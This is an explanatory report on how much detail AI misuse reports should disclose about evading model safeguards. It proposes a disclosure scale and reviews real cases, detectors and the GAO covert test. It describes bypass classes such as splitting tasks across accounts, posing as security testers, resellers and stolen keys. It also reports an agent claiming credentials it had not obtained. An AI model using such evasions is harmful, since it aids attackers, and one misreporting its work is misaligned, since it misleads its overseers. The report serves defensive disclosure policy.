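# How much detail misuse reports should give about evading AI safeguards

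## What misuse reports are and what counts as operational detail

A misuse report is a published account of harmful use of an AI model, or of a test showing that such use is possible. AI companies publish them about their own customers, and auditors, researchers and benchmark makers publish them about models they have tested. Most people who write these reports eventually have to decide how much to reveal about how someone got a model to help with a fraud, a break-in or a weapon despite the measures meant to prevent it. Those details could help investigators at other companies find the same conduct among their own users, but they could also spare someone who wants the same forbidden help the trial and error of getting it.

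Misuse reporting is a recent practice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dates its own reporting to February 2024, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), a short post with one sentence on each of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The uses were mostly mundane (translating papers, fixing code, drafting text for phishing emails), and OpenAI described no evasion of its safeguards. It published a report on propaganda campaigns, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), in May, and in October it counted more than 20 disrupted operations for the year in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). A year later, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) put the running total at over 40 networks in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued reports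 in March, August and November 2025. The November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), covers a single case. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven areas of harm, including biology, where Anthropic knew of no company that had publicly reported misuse before. The totals include only the misuse that companies found and chose to disclose, so they are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical.

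### Safeguards and bypasses

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, partly through human feedback on its answers. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen messages and block the dangerous ones. They ban accounts and refuse service to whole countries. Some now reserve their riskiest capabilities for vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed such defences in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) and repeated a finding by the US standards agency NIST that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

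A bypass is a way of getting past a safeguard. A bypass that works through the wording of prompts is called a jailbreak, and a jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. Some sources use the word "jailbreak" more loosely. The industry consortium MLCommons, in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, counts any deliberate effort by users to bypass safety guardrails as a jailbreak attempt. The narrower sense is more useful here because much real evasion doesn't depend on clever wording. People reach a model from a blocked country through rented servers, buy access from a reseller, or use a key stolen from a paying customer. The developer can respond to a jailbreak with more training or a better classifier, but a stolen key is partly the customer's problem, and a reseller may be a matter for the police or for the company that hosts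 its servers. Who needs to know the details therefore depends on which safeguard failed.

A user who gets past one safeguard may still be stopped by others. Anthropic describes a bird-flu researcher who evaded its regional block and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with the company's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. A report that said only that the researcher "bypassed safeguards" would be accurate but very misleading.

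### Who writes the reports

A developer reporting on its own users usually has the fullest view of what they did, because it holds their conversations and account records and can link accounts to one another. When a weapons group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, Anthropic could see the group return to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

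However, a developer can see only the activity on its own service. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and that an actor may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of content, so it has much less to review when an actor gains access through one of them.

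Developers give public-spirited reasons for publishing. OpenAI argued in its first report that sharing leads to better awareness and a stronger collective defence, and Anthropic hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Publishing can also serve a developer's own interests. A case that ends with a banned account makes the company look vigilant, and a set of cases can support a policy argument. Anthropic's biology chapter, for example, concludes that vetted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. These interests don't make the cases false, but the developer holds the transcripts and picks the examples, and a full account of a bypass also shows where its product failed. When the developer leaves out how its safeguards were evaded, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it was being cautious or avoiding embarrassment.

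Government testers work with two very different levels of access, neither of which shows what real offenders are doing. For the covert test in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the auditors used four popular chatbots and saw what a customer would see, including refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts. According to the trade outlet CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to the systems that monitor for misuse. A tester with that access may be able to explain why a bypass works, whereas GAO could establish only that it did.

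GAO and testers who work inside a company's systems also have different incentives. GAO has no product to protect, and a clear result helps it do its job for Congress. Even so, it was discreet about the companies. It named the four chatbots but labeled their results Platforms A to D. A tester inside a company's systems depends on that company to grant access again, and so has a reason to be tactful that is unrelated to public danger.

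Outside researchers see the model's answers to their own prompts and know what the attempt cost them, but they do not see what other users do. The headline result of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI published the ranking with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, so the result also supports the case for that standard. Researchers gain reputation and influence from findings like this. They also have a professional reason to publish their methods that others who write misuse reports mostly lack, because peers trust a result more when they can repeat it.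 Even without the methods, the ranking can help buyers avoid vulnerable models and help attackers choose targets.

Benchmark makers run the same tests on many models so they can compare products and track them over time. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is meant for people choosing a model, and part of it measures whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. On requests for help with chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

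Benchmark makers lose little by withholding the attacks, since their readers want the score. Gray Swan keeps test items private to keep them out of training data, because a model that has already seen the test will score misleadingly well. MLCommons withholds its attack strings to avoid enabling malicious use, and cites the norms of cybersecurity. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also omits the names of the tested systems, which leaves buyers with very little information for choosing between them.

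The boundaries between these authors are loose. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a benchmark, and Gray Swan collects its test attacks from public competitions. An author's position in a given case is what matters for disclosure, above all whether they are describing a stranger's conduct or their own experiment. The experimenter knows every step of the bypass and could print all of it, while the developer has to reconstruct the steps from records.

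### Three kinds of detail

Misuse reports mix information about who the actor was, what harm they did and with what tools, and how they evaded the model's safeguards. In a fraud case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the actor was an app studio in China. It ran a network of more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio evaded safeguards by buying access through resellers to get around the regional block, and by giving the model instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single exchange revealed the scheme.

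An author should often give more of one kind of detail than another because the risks differ. Naming an actor can ruin the life of someone wrongly accused. Describing the harm and the tools helps victims check whether an attack reached them, which is why Anthropic published web domains and a server address used by the dating network. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, partly because the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. It still explained in general terms how they had gained access to Claude from places where the company offers no service.

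Everything that follows is about how people evade a model's safeguards. The word "evasion" causes some confusion because attackers evade other defences too. One Russian espionage group in the same report used AI agents to rewrite its malware until antivirus products stopped detecting it. This use of AI to evade security software belongs with the harm and the tools, and security companies have long experience of deciding how much to publish about it. How the group got Claude to do the work is a separate matter, and there is much less experience of deciding how much to publish about that.

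### Five levels of detail

The labels "detailed" and "vague" are too coarse for deciding what to print, so we use the scale below. We devised it for this report and it is not an industry standard. It applies only to information about the evasion of safeguards.

1. Occurrence. The author states that someone got past a safeguard.
2. Class of technique. The author names the general type of bypass, such as roleplay or splitting up a task.
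3. Pattern and signs. The author describes how the conduct unfolded and what traces it left, fully enough for another investigator to look for it.
4. Reproducible method. The author gives the steps, their order and the conditions they depend on, fully enough for a reader of ordinary skill to repeat the bypass.
5. Working material. The author prints the prompts, scripts or settings themselves, which a reader can copy and use without understanding them.

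One sentence about an invented case can move through the first three levels as detail is added. "A user got the model's help in building fake sign-in pages" is level 1. Adding "by dividing the work into requests that each looked harmless" brings it to level 2. Adding "sent in short sessions from accounts opened in the same week, each account picking up where another had left off" brings it to level 3. A reader of the whole sentence knows what to search for in account records but has no wording that would get a request past a refusal.

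Published passages fall at different levels, sometimes within one document. In the summary of its covert test, GAO wrote only that it had used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which is barely above level 1. A year earlier, its general briefing on malicious use had named three classes of technique and described each in a short paragraph, which is level 2. Naming the techniques in the test report would have tied them to a success against a particular current product, which the briefing did not do. Anthropic reached level 3 when it described an account that a reseller had opened from a randomly generated email address shortly before use. It also reported that the account's logins traced back to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned.

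Operational detail is information about the evasion that a reader can use to search for the conduct or to repeat it. For most readers it begins at level 3. Specialists can sometimes do a lot with level 2, because they know the field well enough to start from the name of a technique.

The levels measure how completely an author has described a bypass, not how dangerous the description is. A prompt that every developer now blocks is level 5 but may be nearly useless to an attacker. The name of a technique alone can be useful if the flaw is still open and nobody else has thought of it. Investigators need the list of signs at level 3 to find the next case, but an offender who reads it learns what to stop doing.

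## Working out which details defenders can use

A detail that could help an offender is worth publishing only if a defender can use it. Defenders see and control different things, so a detail that is useful to one may be useless to another.

### What each reader can act on

Other AI developers benefit most from detail about evasion, because they run similar safeguards and often face the same people. Level 2, the class of technique, is enough for them to start testing. If they read that an actor split a forbidden job into harmless-looking tasks, they can try this on their own model. They need the signs at level 3 to find out whether anyone has already done it on their service. A reproducible method (level 4) would save their testers time, and working prompts (level 5) would let them check that a particular wording no longer works, although large developers employ people who can write such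 prompts themselves.

Businesses that build on models, such as a travel company with a booking assistant, usually can't retrain the model, but they can log what their users type. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes two signs to look for in those logs. One is a run of near-duplicates of a request the model has already refused. The other is a sudden change in what the user wants, for example from ordinary questions to running code or reaching sensitive data. Both signs are at level 3, and a business can watch for them without seeing a successful jailbreak.

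These businesses also hold the keys that connect their software to the model. In one 2026 campaign, a lone hacktivist searched public software containers for exposed keys and rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Anthropic advises companies to guard AI keys as seriously as the credentials for their live systems. It also lists places where criminals look for keys, including public code, mobile app files and websites. The list makes the advice much more useful because a business can search the same places and replace any key it finds. Criminals learn little from the list, since they search those places constantly.

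Network defenders, the security staff who protect an organisation's computers, see traffic and files but not the attacker's conversation with the model. How an intruder talked Claude into writing an exploit doesn't affect whether a firewall blocks it. Defenders need the addresses, files and tools involved. These details describe the harm rather than the evasion, so an author can often give network defenders everything they want while staying at level 1 on the bypass.

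Legislators and regulators mostly need levels 1 and 2, together with figures on scale and severity, to decide whether a warning or a rule is justified. In the week of Anthropic's September 2026 report, three US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of systematically copying the capabilities of American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Such an accusation has to name the conduct and who is responsible, but it doesn't have to include any prompts. Police and intelligence investigators need far more detail, which a developer can give them directly.

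For most of the public, level 1 is enough if the author also describes the harm. Someone chatting with a fake dating profile would benefit from knowing that networks of these profiles exist and how they make money, but not from knowing how the operator bought access to the model.

### Why indicators expire and habits last

An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace that defenders can search for, such as an internet address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a guide from the body that develops internet standards, ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Security staff call this ranking the Pyramid of Pain. Hashes are at the bottom because an attacker can change a file's hash by recompiling the program, though a hash identifies one exact file with practically no false alarms. Addresses and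 domain names take a little more effort to replace. The attacker's tools and methods are at the top because the whole operation depends on them, which makes them hard to change. They are also less precise indicators, since innocent people may use the same tools or behave in similar ways.

By this logic, the exact wording of a jailbreak is close to a hash. It identifies one attempt precisely, but the attacker can change it in seconds. A behavioural sign, such as several new accounts each picking up work where another left off, belongs near the top. The attacker can't remove it by rephrasing prompts, and may have to give up the arrangement that made the evasion work.

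Most indicators never catch anything. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) studied about 14 million indicators at a company with more than 300,000 employees and found that only 5,789, or about one in 2,400, appeared in the company's traffic over two years. Some types also went stale quickly. The company would have caught 90% of the sightings of email-related indicators by watching for just 38 days at a time. Surprisingly, hashes stayed useful for longer than internet addresses, even though they are at the bottom of the pyramid. The likely reason is that although an attacker can abandon a hash at will, old copies of the file keep it forever, whereas an address may pass to an innocent customer of the same hosting company. An author who prints addresses should therefore say when the attacker last used them.

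A low hit rate isn't a reason to withhold indicators, because they take little effort to use. Paine gives the example of a small manufacturer that supplies a critical part. It has only basic security and could never investigate a sophisticated intruder, but it can load a list of addresses into its firewall. It does need some context with the list, and Paine warns that removing the context of an attack to protect privacy can make indicators much less useful.

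AI may shorten the life of indicators further. The Russian espionage group whose AI agents rewrote its malware had automated the process, so each detection triggered a rebuild. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. But rebuilding the malware does not change the rest of the operation. The group got in mainly through phishing that abused the legitimate sign-in process for cloud email, and defenders can watch for that behavior however often the files change.

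### Building a detector from a description

Developers can look for an offender's conduct without having the offender's prompts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) takes only a few facts from its motivating example, Anthropic's November 2025 espionage case. The attackers had split an intrusion into small tasks that looked defensive, and Anthropic had recognised the intrusion by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. An ordinary monitor reads one conversation at a time, so it can miss this kind of misuse.

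Their detector compares conversations across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with requests of similar meaning from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and judges whether they form a single campaign. In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the detector caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the detector caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%. The detector's advantage narrowed as the harmless share grew, and that share is probably much larger still on a real service.

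Six testers then attacked the detector for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. Attackers who worked hard to disguise their tasks could still partly succeed.

The short description therefore let Brown and colleagues design a detector but not test it on the real campaign. They had no transcripts and had to build an imitation, so their figures show how well the detector catches the imitation. Anthropic also did not specify how the group distributed its activity across identities, though it could have done so in a sentence. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by some of the same researchers, notes this omission while citing the case in support of monitoring each account over time. If each account carried out a whole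 intrusion, the history of a single account would have revealed it. If the group scattered the tasks over many accounts, only a comparison between accounts would have worked. Other developers need to know which method the group used to decide what kind of detector to build, and telling them would not help anyone write a prompt.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts from an expert's list of the components of harmful projects, rather than from a case. The components might include a form that captures passwords or code that sends emails. The detector records which components each user has obtained across sessions and flags anyone who has collected enough parts of a listed project. Harmless sessions in between don't dilute this record, though they would dilute an average. Isak and Dressman prefer to track what the model produced rather than what the user claimed to want, because a user can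 change a cover story much more easily than the thing they need built. A misuse report that named the components an actor had gathered, without reproducing them, would give other developers an entry for their own lists. The method assumes that the offender stays with one account.

Defenders can use a written description of misuse almost directly with some tools. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a freely downloadable model that classifies text according to written policies the operator supplies when running it. A developer could turn a published account of some conduct into such a policy the same day, although another system would still have to gather the related sessions for the model to read. Developers who hold the transcripts can also build a classifier for the specific activity. Anthropic began building one after a data-extortion case, according to its *Threat Intelligence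 Report* (2025).

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides some evidence about what such a description should contain. It tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well both when a user had split up a harmful job and when a third party had hidden an instruction in material that the agent read. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation were barely better than chance at spotting the hidden instructions. However, every monitor was poor at locating the point where a split-up job turned harmful. An investigator who has worked through a real case knows which action first made the purpose recognisable, and reporting that action would help other developers address this weakness in their monitors.

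### The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 report

Many security researchers had dismissed the espionage report that Brown and colleagues found useful. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

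Anthropic described the type of evasion technique and some signs of the activity. The operators split up the work and claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms testing defences. The signs included a peak rate of several operations per second and far more data going into the model than text coming out. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise or name the open-source hacking tools the group relied on.

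In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote of Anthropic's report on the campaign: "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who goes by Kostas T, who scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and another specialist, djnn, who asked how an emergency response team was supposed to identify an AI agent in its network. The article also pointed out that the security company Volexity had published both indicators and methods a month earlier, for a group that Volexity believed was using language models. In a news story archived by the AI Incident Database, the researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "marketing guff". The story adds that BleepingComputer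 asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements. That answers the complaint for those organisations, but Paine's small manufacturer is unlikely to be one of them.

The critics had a good case as network defenders. Hashes of the hacking tools would probably have added little, since Beaumont himself wrote that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. The addresses of the group's servers would have been more useful, because any organisation could have searched its logs for them. But the critics quoted here judged the report only by what network defenders needed, and didn't consider that another AI developer could look for the request rate, the imbalance between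 input and output, and the cover story.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked for much more detail, including prompts and code samples. She wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. An author could answer all these questions with counts and a description of the failures, without including the prompts. Anthropic had already answered some of them. It reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, and that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did themselves.

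In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the research firm Forrester defended publishing such reports. It conceded that they are partly marketing, meant to convince corporate buyers that the vendor detects and stops misuse. But it argued that they are still valuable because only the model providers can see this activity, and that security teams who dismiss them as hype will be less prepared. It recommended using the reports to brief boards, design tests of a company's own defences, and justify tighter limits on what AI agents may do. Levels 1 and 2 are enough for nearly all of these uses. Forrester's argument is therefore a good reason to publish reports, but it offers little support for including more detail. It also does not help a network defender who wants to know whether the group got in.

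The report also reached politicians. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". A senator has little use for server addresses but needs reasons to believe the claims. SC Media, a security trade publication, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the group to China, but accepted that this did not make the attribution wrong. More detail about the bypass would not have helped Murphy judge the claims or the attribution. By September 2026 Anthropic was printing indicators in its public report.

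### What 832 banned accounts add

Anthropic could answer some of the questions a single case leaves open by counting techniques across many accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, limited to those with enough detail about what the user did. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques used, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers operate. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining access or stealing data. The study recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

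Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a user who built working malware still got points even with no known victim. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

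The most common activities were poor indicators of risk. Some 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and 84% sought help with hiding from security products, at about the same rate among the most and least dangerous users. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from machine to machine inside a breached network). Their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its AI agent chained the stages of an attack together by itself, a behavior that has no entry in ATT&CK.

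Anthropic says it has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) to cover the high-risk behaviours. It is also developing signals for conduct missing from the catalogue, such as an agent carrying out many steps by itself. It now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests for ransomware. Guru and colleagues give no figures for how much more misuse the changes catch.

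Unlike a single case, an aggregate study lets defenders compare offenders. The 832 accounts show that it would be a mistake to build a detector that looks for a wide range of techniques, as someone who had read only about GTG-1002 might reasonably do. An aggregate study also exposes less, because readers learn how common a behaviour is but not how any one person managed it. A single case better shows how the parts of an operation fit together, and in what order.

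The study has gaps that matter to anyone building a detector from it. It covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it provides no evidence about users who escaped notice. It also has no harmless accounts for comparison, so it can't show how many false alarms a sign would cause. The link between lateral movement and risk may also be partly circular, since Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities weighted most heavily in their scoring.

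A more basic limitation is that the 84% figure does not describe how anyone got past Claude's safeguards. ATT&CK catalogues attacks on computers and networks, and its "defense evasion" category covers hiding from the victim's security. A similar count of bypasses, by class and by the signs that accompanied them, would help other developers decide what to test first without teaching anyone a method.

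### A test for each detail

Before publishing a detail about a bypass, an author can identify the reader it is for, say what that reader will do with it, and ask whether they could do the same thing with less detail. The table applies this test to some of the details above.

| Detail | Reader | Action | Would a lower level do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor posed as a security firm testing defences (level 2) | Other developers | Test their own models with similar cover stories | No. Level 1 gives them nothing to test. |
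| How the actor spread tasks across accounts (level 3) | Other developers | Choose between monitoring single accounts and comparing many | No. The class of technique fits either arrangement. |
| Where the actor found exposed keys (level 3) | Businesses that build on models | Search those places and replace their keys | No. "Stolen keys" does not say where to look. |
| The full sequence of requests (level 4) | Other developers | Build a detector for the conduct | Usually. The pattern and the first revealing action are enough to start. |
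| The exact wording of the cover story (level 5) | Other developers | Check that a classifier blocks it | Mostly. Their testers can write their own versions. |
| The exact wording of the cover story (level 5) | Network defenders | None | They can do without it altogether. |

The action has to be specific, because "raising awareness" would justify almost any detail, and level 1 usually achieves it anyway. The reader also has to be able to take the action, so an author should ask a few of the intended readers before deciding what to include. Asking a network defender about the November 2025 report would have brought up the missing addresses before publication, and asking another developer might have led to an added sentence about how the group divided its work between accounts.

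## Estimating what attackers would gain

A detail that helps defenders may still help attackers more. To judge this, an author has to estimate how much misuse publishing the detail would add. That is usually far less than all the misuse the bypass makes possible, because some attackers already know the trick, others couldn't carry it out, and the developer may fix the flaw before many people have read about it.

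### Who learns something from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI had held back the largest version in February 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show how easy it was. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether these arguments work outside software. They considered only the effect on security, not other benefits of openness such as scientific progress.

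How much attackers would gain from a publication depends on two factors. The first is called counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out alone or hearing it from other attackers. The second is whether they would notice the publication, understand it and be able to use it, which depends partly on how complete it is. Some publications contain everything a person needs to do harm, while others are useless without a lot of extra skill and money.

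An expert would have found the knowledge anyway and a complete novice can't apply it, so the people who gain most are those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of ability. The zone's boundaries depend on the form of the publication. Finished code that exploits a software flaw, for example, extends the zone down to people with hardly any skill.

The same is true of jailbreaks. The name of a technique (level 2) mainly helps skilled people who hadn't thought of it, whereas nearly anyone can paste in a working prompt (level 5). Each step up the scale also helps people with less skill, who presumably far outnumber the skilled ones.

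Authors sometimes excuse a risky detail by saying that someone else will publish it soon, or that it adds little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both excuses because every researcher in a field could use them. They argue that researchers should choose the policy they want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for AI companies, since several of them describe the same kinds of evasion and each could add a detail that looks harmless on its own. It seems too strict for a jailbreak that has been on public forums for a year, because withholding it now would not make it harder to find.

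Whether defenders benefit depends on the same two factors. Publication also has to prompt more people to work on a solution, an effective solution has to be possible, and the people at risk have to adopt it. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge, which is the main risk of printing the signs of misuse at level 3.

### Why AI may differ from software

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Attackers would also have found many of the flaws themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a software flaw is often good for security, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix.

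They contrast this with a flaw in door locks. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks, which was expensive. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the custom in computer security, where fixes are cheap and researchers publish the flaws they find.

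Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe also did not think that automatic detection would solve the problem. When the team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, removed the articles that its own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A detector for fake voices might also require surveillance of ordinary calls and raise many false alarms. In addition, the defenders are often large technology companies that could reach the same insights without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of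 AI cases, and more often than in software.

This conclusion is about AI research, such as new models and the code for building them, so it doesn't settle what to do about a bypass. A hosted chatbot (one that runs on the developer's own computers) is as easy to repair as a website in that the developer can update it for every user at once. But the repair is often only partial, because a developer can block one wording of a jailbreak within days and still be open to the general technique. Dividing a harmful project into innocent-looking requests works because the model is supposed to help with innocent requests, and the developer can't stop it from doing so without ruining the product. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the developer can't repair the copies people already have. An author therefore has to find out how fixable the particular bypass is, and on which models.

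### Rating how serious a bypass is

Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension. The scale grades only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It is a draft that Anthropic is developing with industry partners so that companies and governments can discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

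An assessor scores a jailbreak on four factors and adds up the scores. All four matter to someone deciding what to print:

| Factor | Scores high if | What it means for an author |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts something their existing tools do not | There is little harm in describing a bypass that yields only what other tools already offer |
| Breadth | It works on many kinds of target or task | Choosing a mild example doesn't contain the risk, because readers can apply the technique elsewhere |
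| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little skill with language models to mount an attack | A rough description of an easy technique may be enough for an attacker. With a hard one, most of the risk is in finished prompts and scripts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Printing a public technique adds little. Printing a confidential one may be the only way attackers learn it |

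Assessors measure capability gain against what attackers can get elsewhere at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when supposedly no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that did the same today would get zero for capability gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A zero on this factor ends the scoring at CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Authors can make the same comparison before publishing, and should repeat it if a report has been waiting for several months.

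However, the scale rates the severity of a jailbreak, not the harm that publishing it would add. A jailbreak that is already all over the internet gets the full score for discoverability, which raises its severity rating. One that took specialists months to find, and that they reported only to the developer, gets zero for discoverability, even though publishing it would do far more damage. An author who used the rating to decide what to publish could therefore withhold details that are already public and release ones that would help attackers.

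A better way to use the scale is to score the bypass twice, once as things stand and once as they would be the day after publication. The capability gain and breadth would stay the same, but discoverability could jump from zero to the maximum. A published script could also make weaponisation easier, since readers would no longer need the skill to write one. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how much publication would help attackers.

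The four factors don't include the time needed for a repair, although it is crucial for disclosure. Assessors can consider it only after weighing those factors, when they may raise the level for a jailbreak that has no near-term fix. They may also raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired ones. A harmless fragment may complete one from another company, so authors should look at what other companies have published.

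Assessors can't lower a level below the initial result, but a company rating flaws in its own product could still score the four factors too leniently.

### What GAO's covert test adds

The best-known recent evidence about what a determined user can get is GAO's covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, dated October 2026 and released in November. Experts helped the auditors choose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The auditors randomly assigned two of the four platforms to each scenario. They ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

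The most detailed secondary account is a blog post, Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). It describes investigators who posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on free accounts and later paid for three of the services for higher usage limits. They planned to stop each test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

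All four platforms produced such information in under 12 hours. Two gave plans for a vehicle bomb, one for a drone attack on the grid, and one for a firearms attack on the grid. All four suggested specific targets, and three suggested when to attack. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, and the auditors got around them each time.

GAO checked the plans with experts and visited some of the locations. According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan made with it, even if the attack might not succeed. The site visits turned up mistakes. The Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions roads in the wrong places in one plan and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another. GAO also acknowledged that the information wasn't new. The platforms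 added speed by assembling it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months.

The start of the test is the most interesting part for disclosure. Brinsa reports that the investigators first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. The investigators then succeeded by improvising, basing each follow-up on the platform's last answer. GAO's summary confirms that common techniques succeeded but doesn't mention the failed prompts, so the claim that they failed rests on Brinsa's account.

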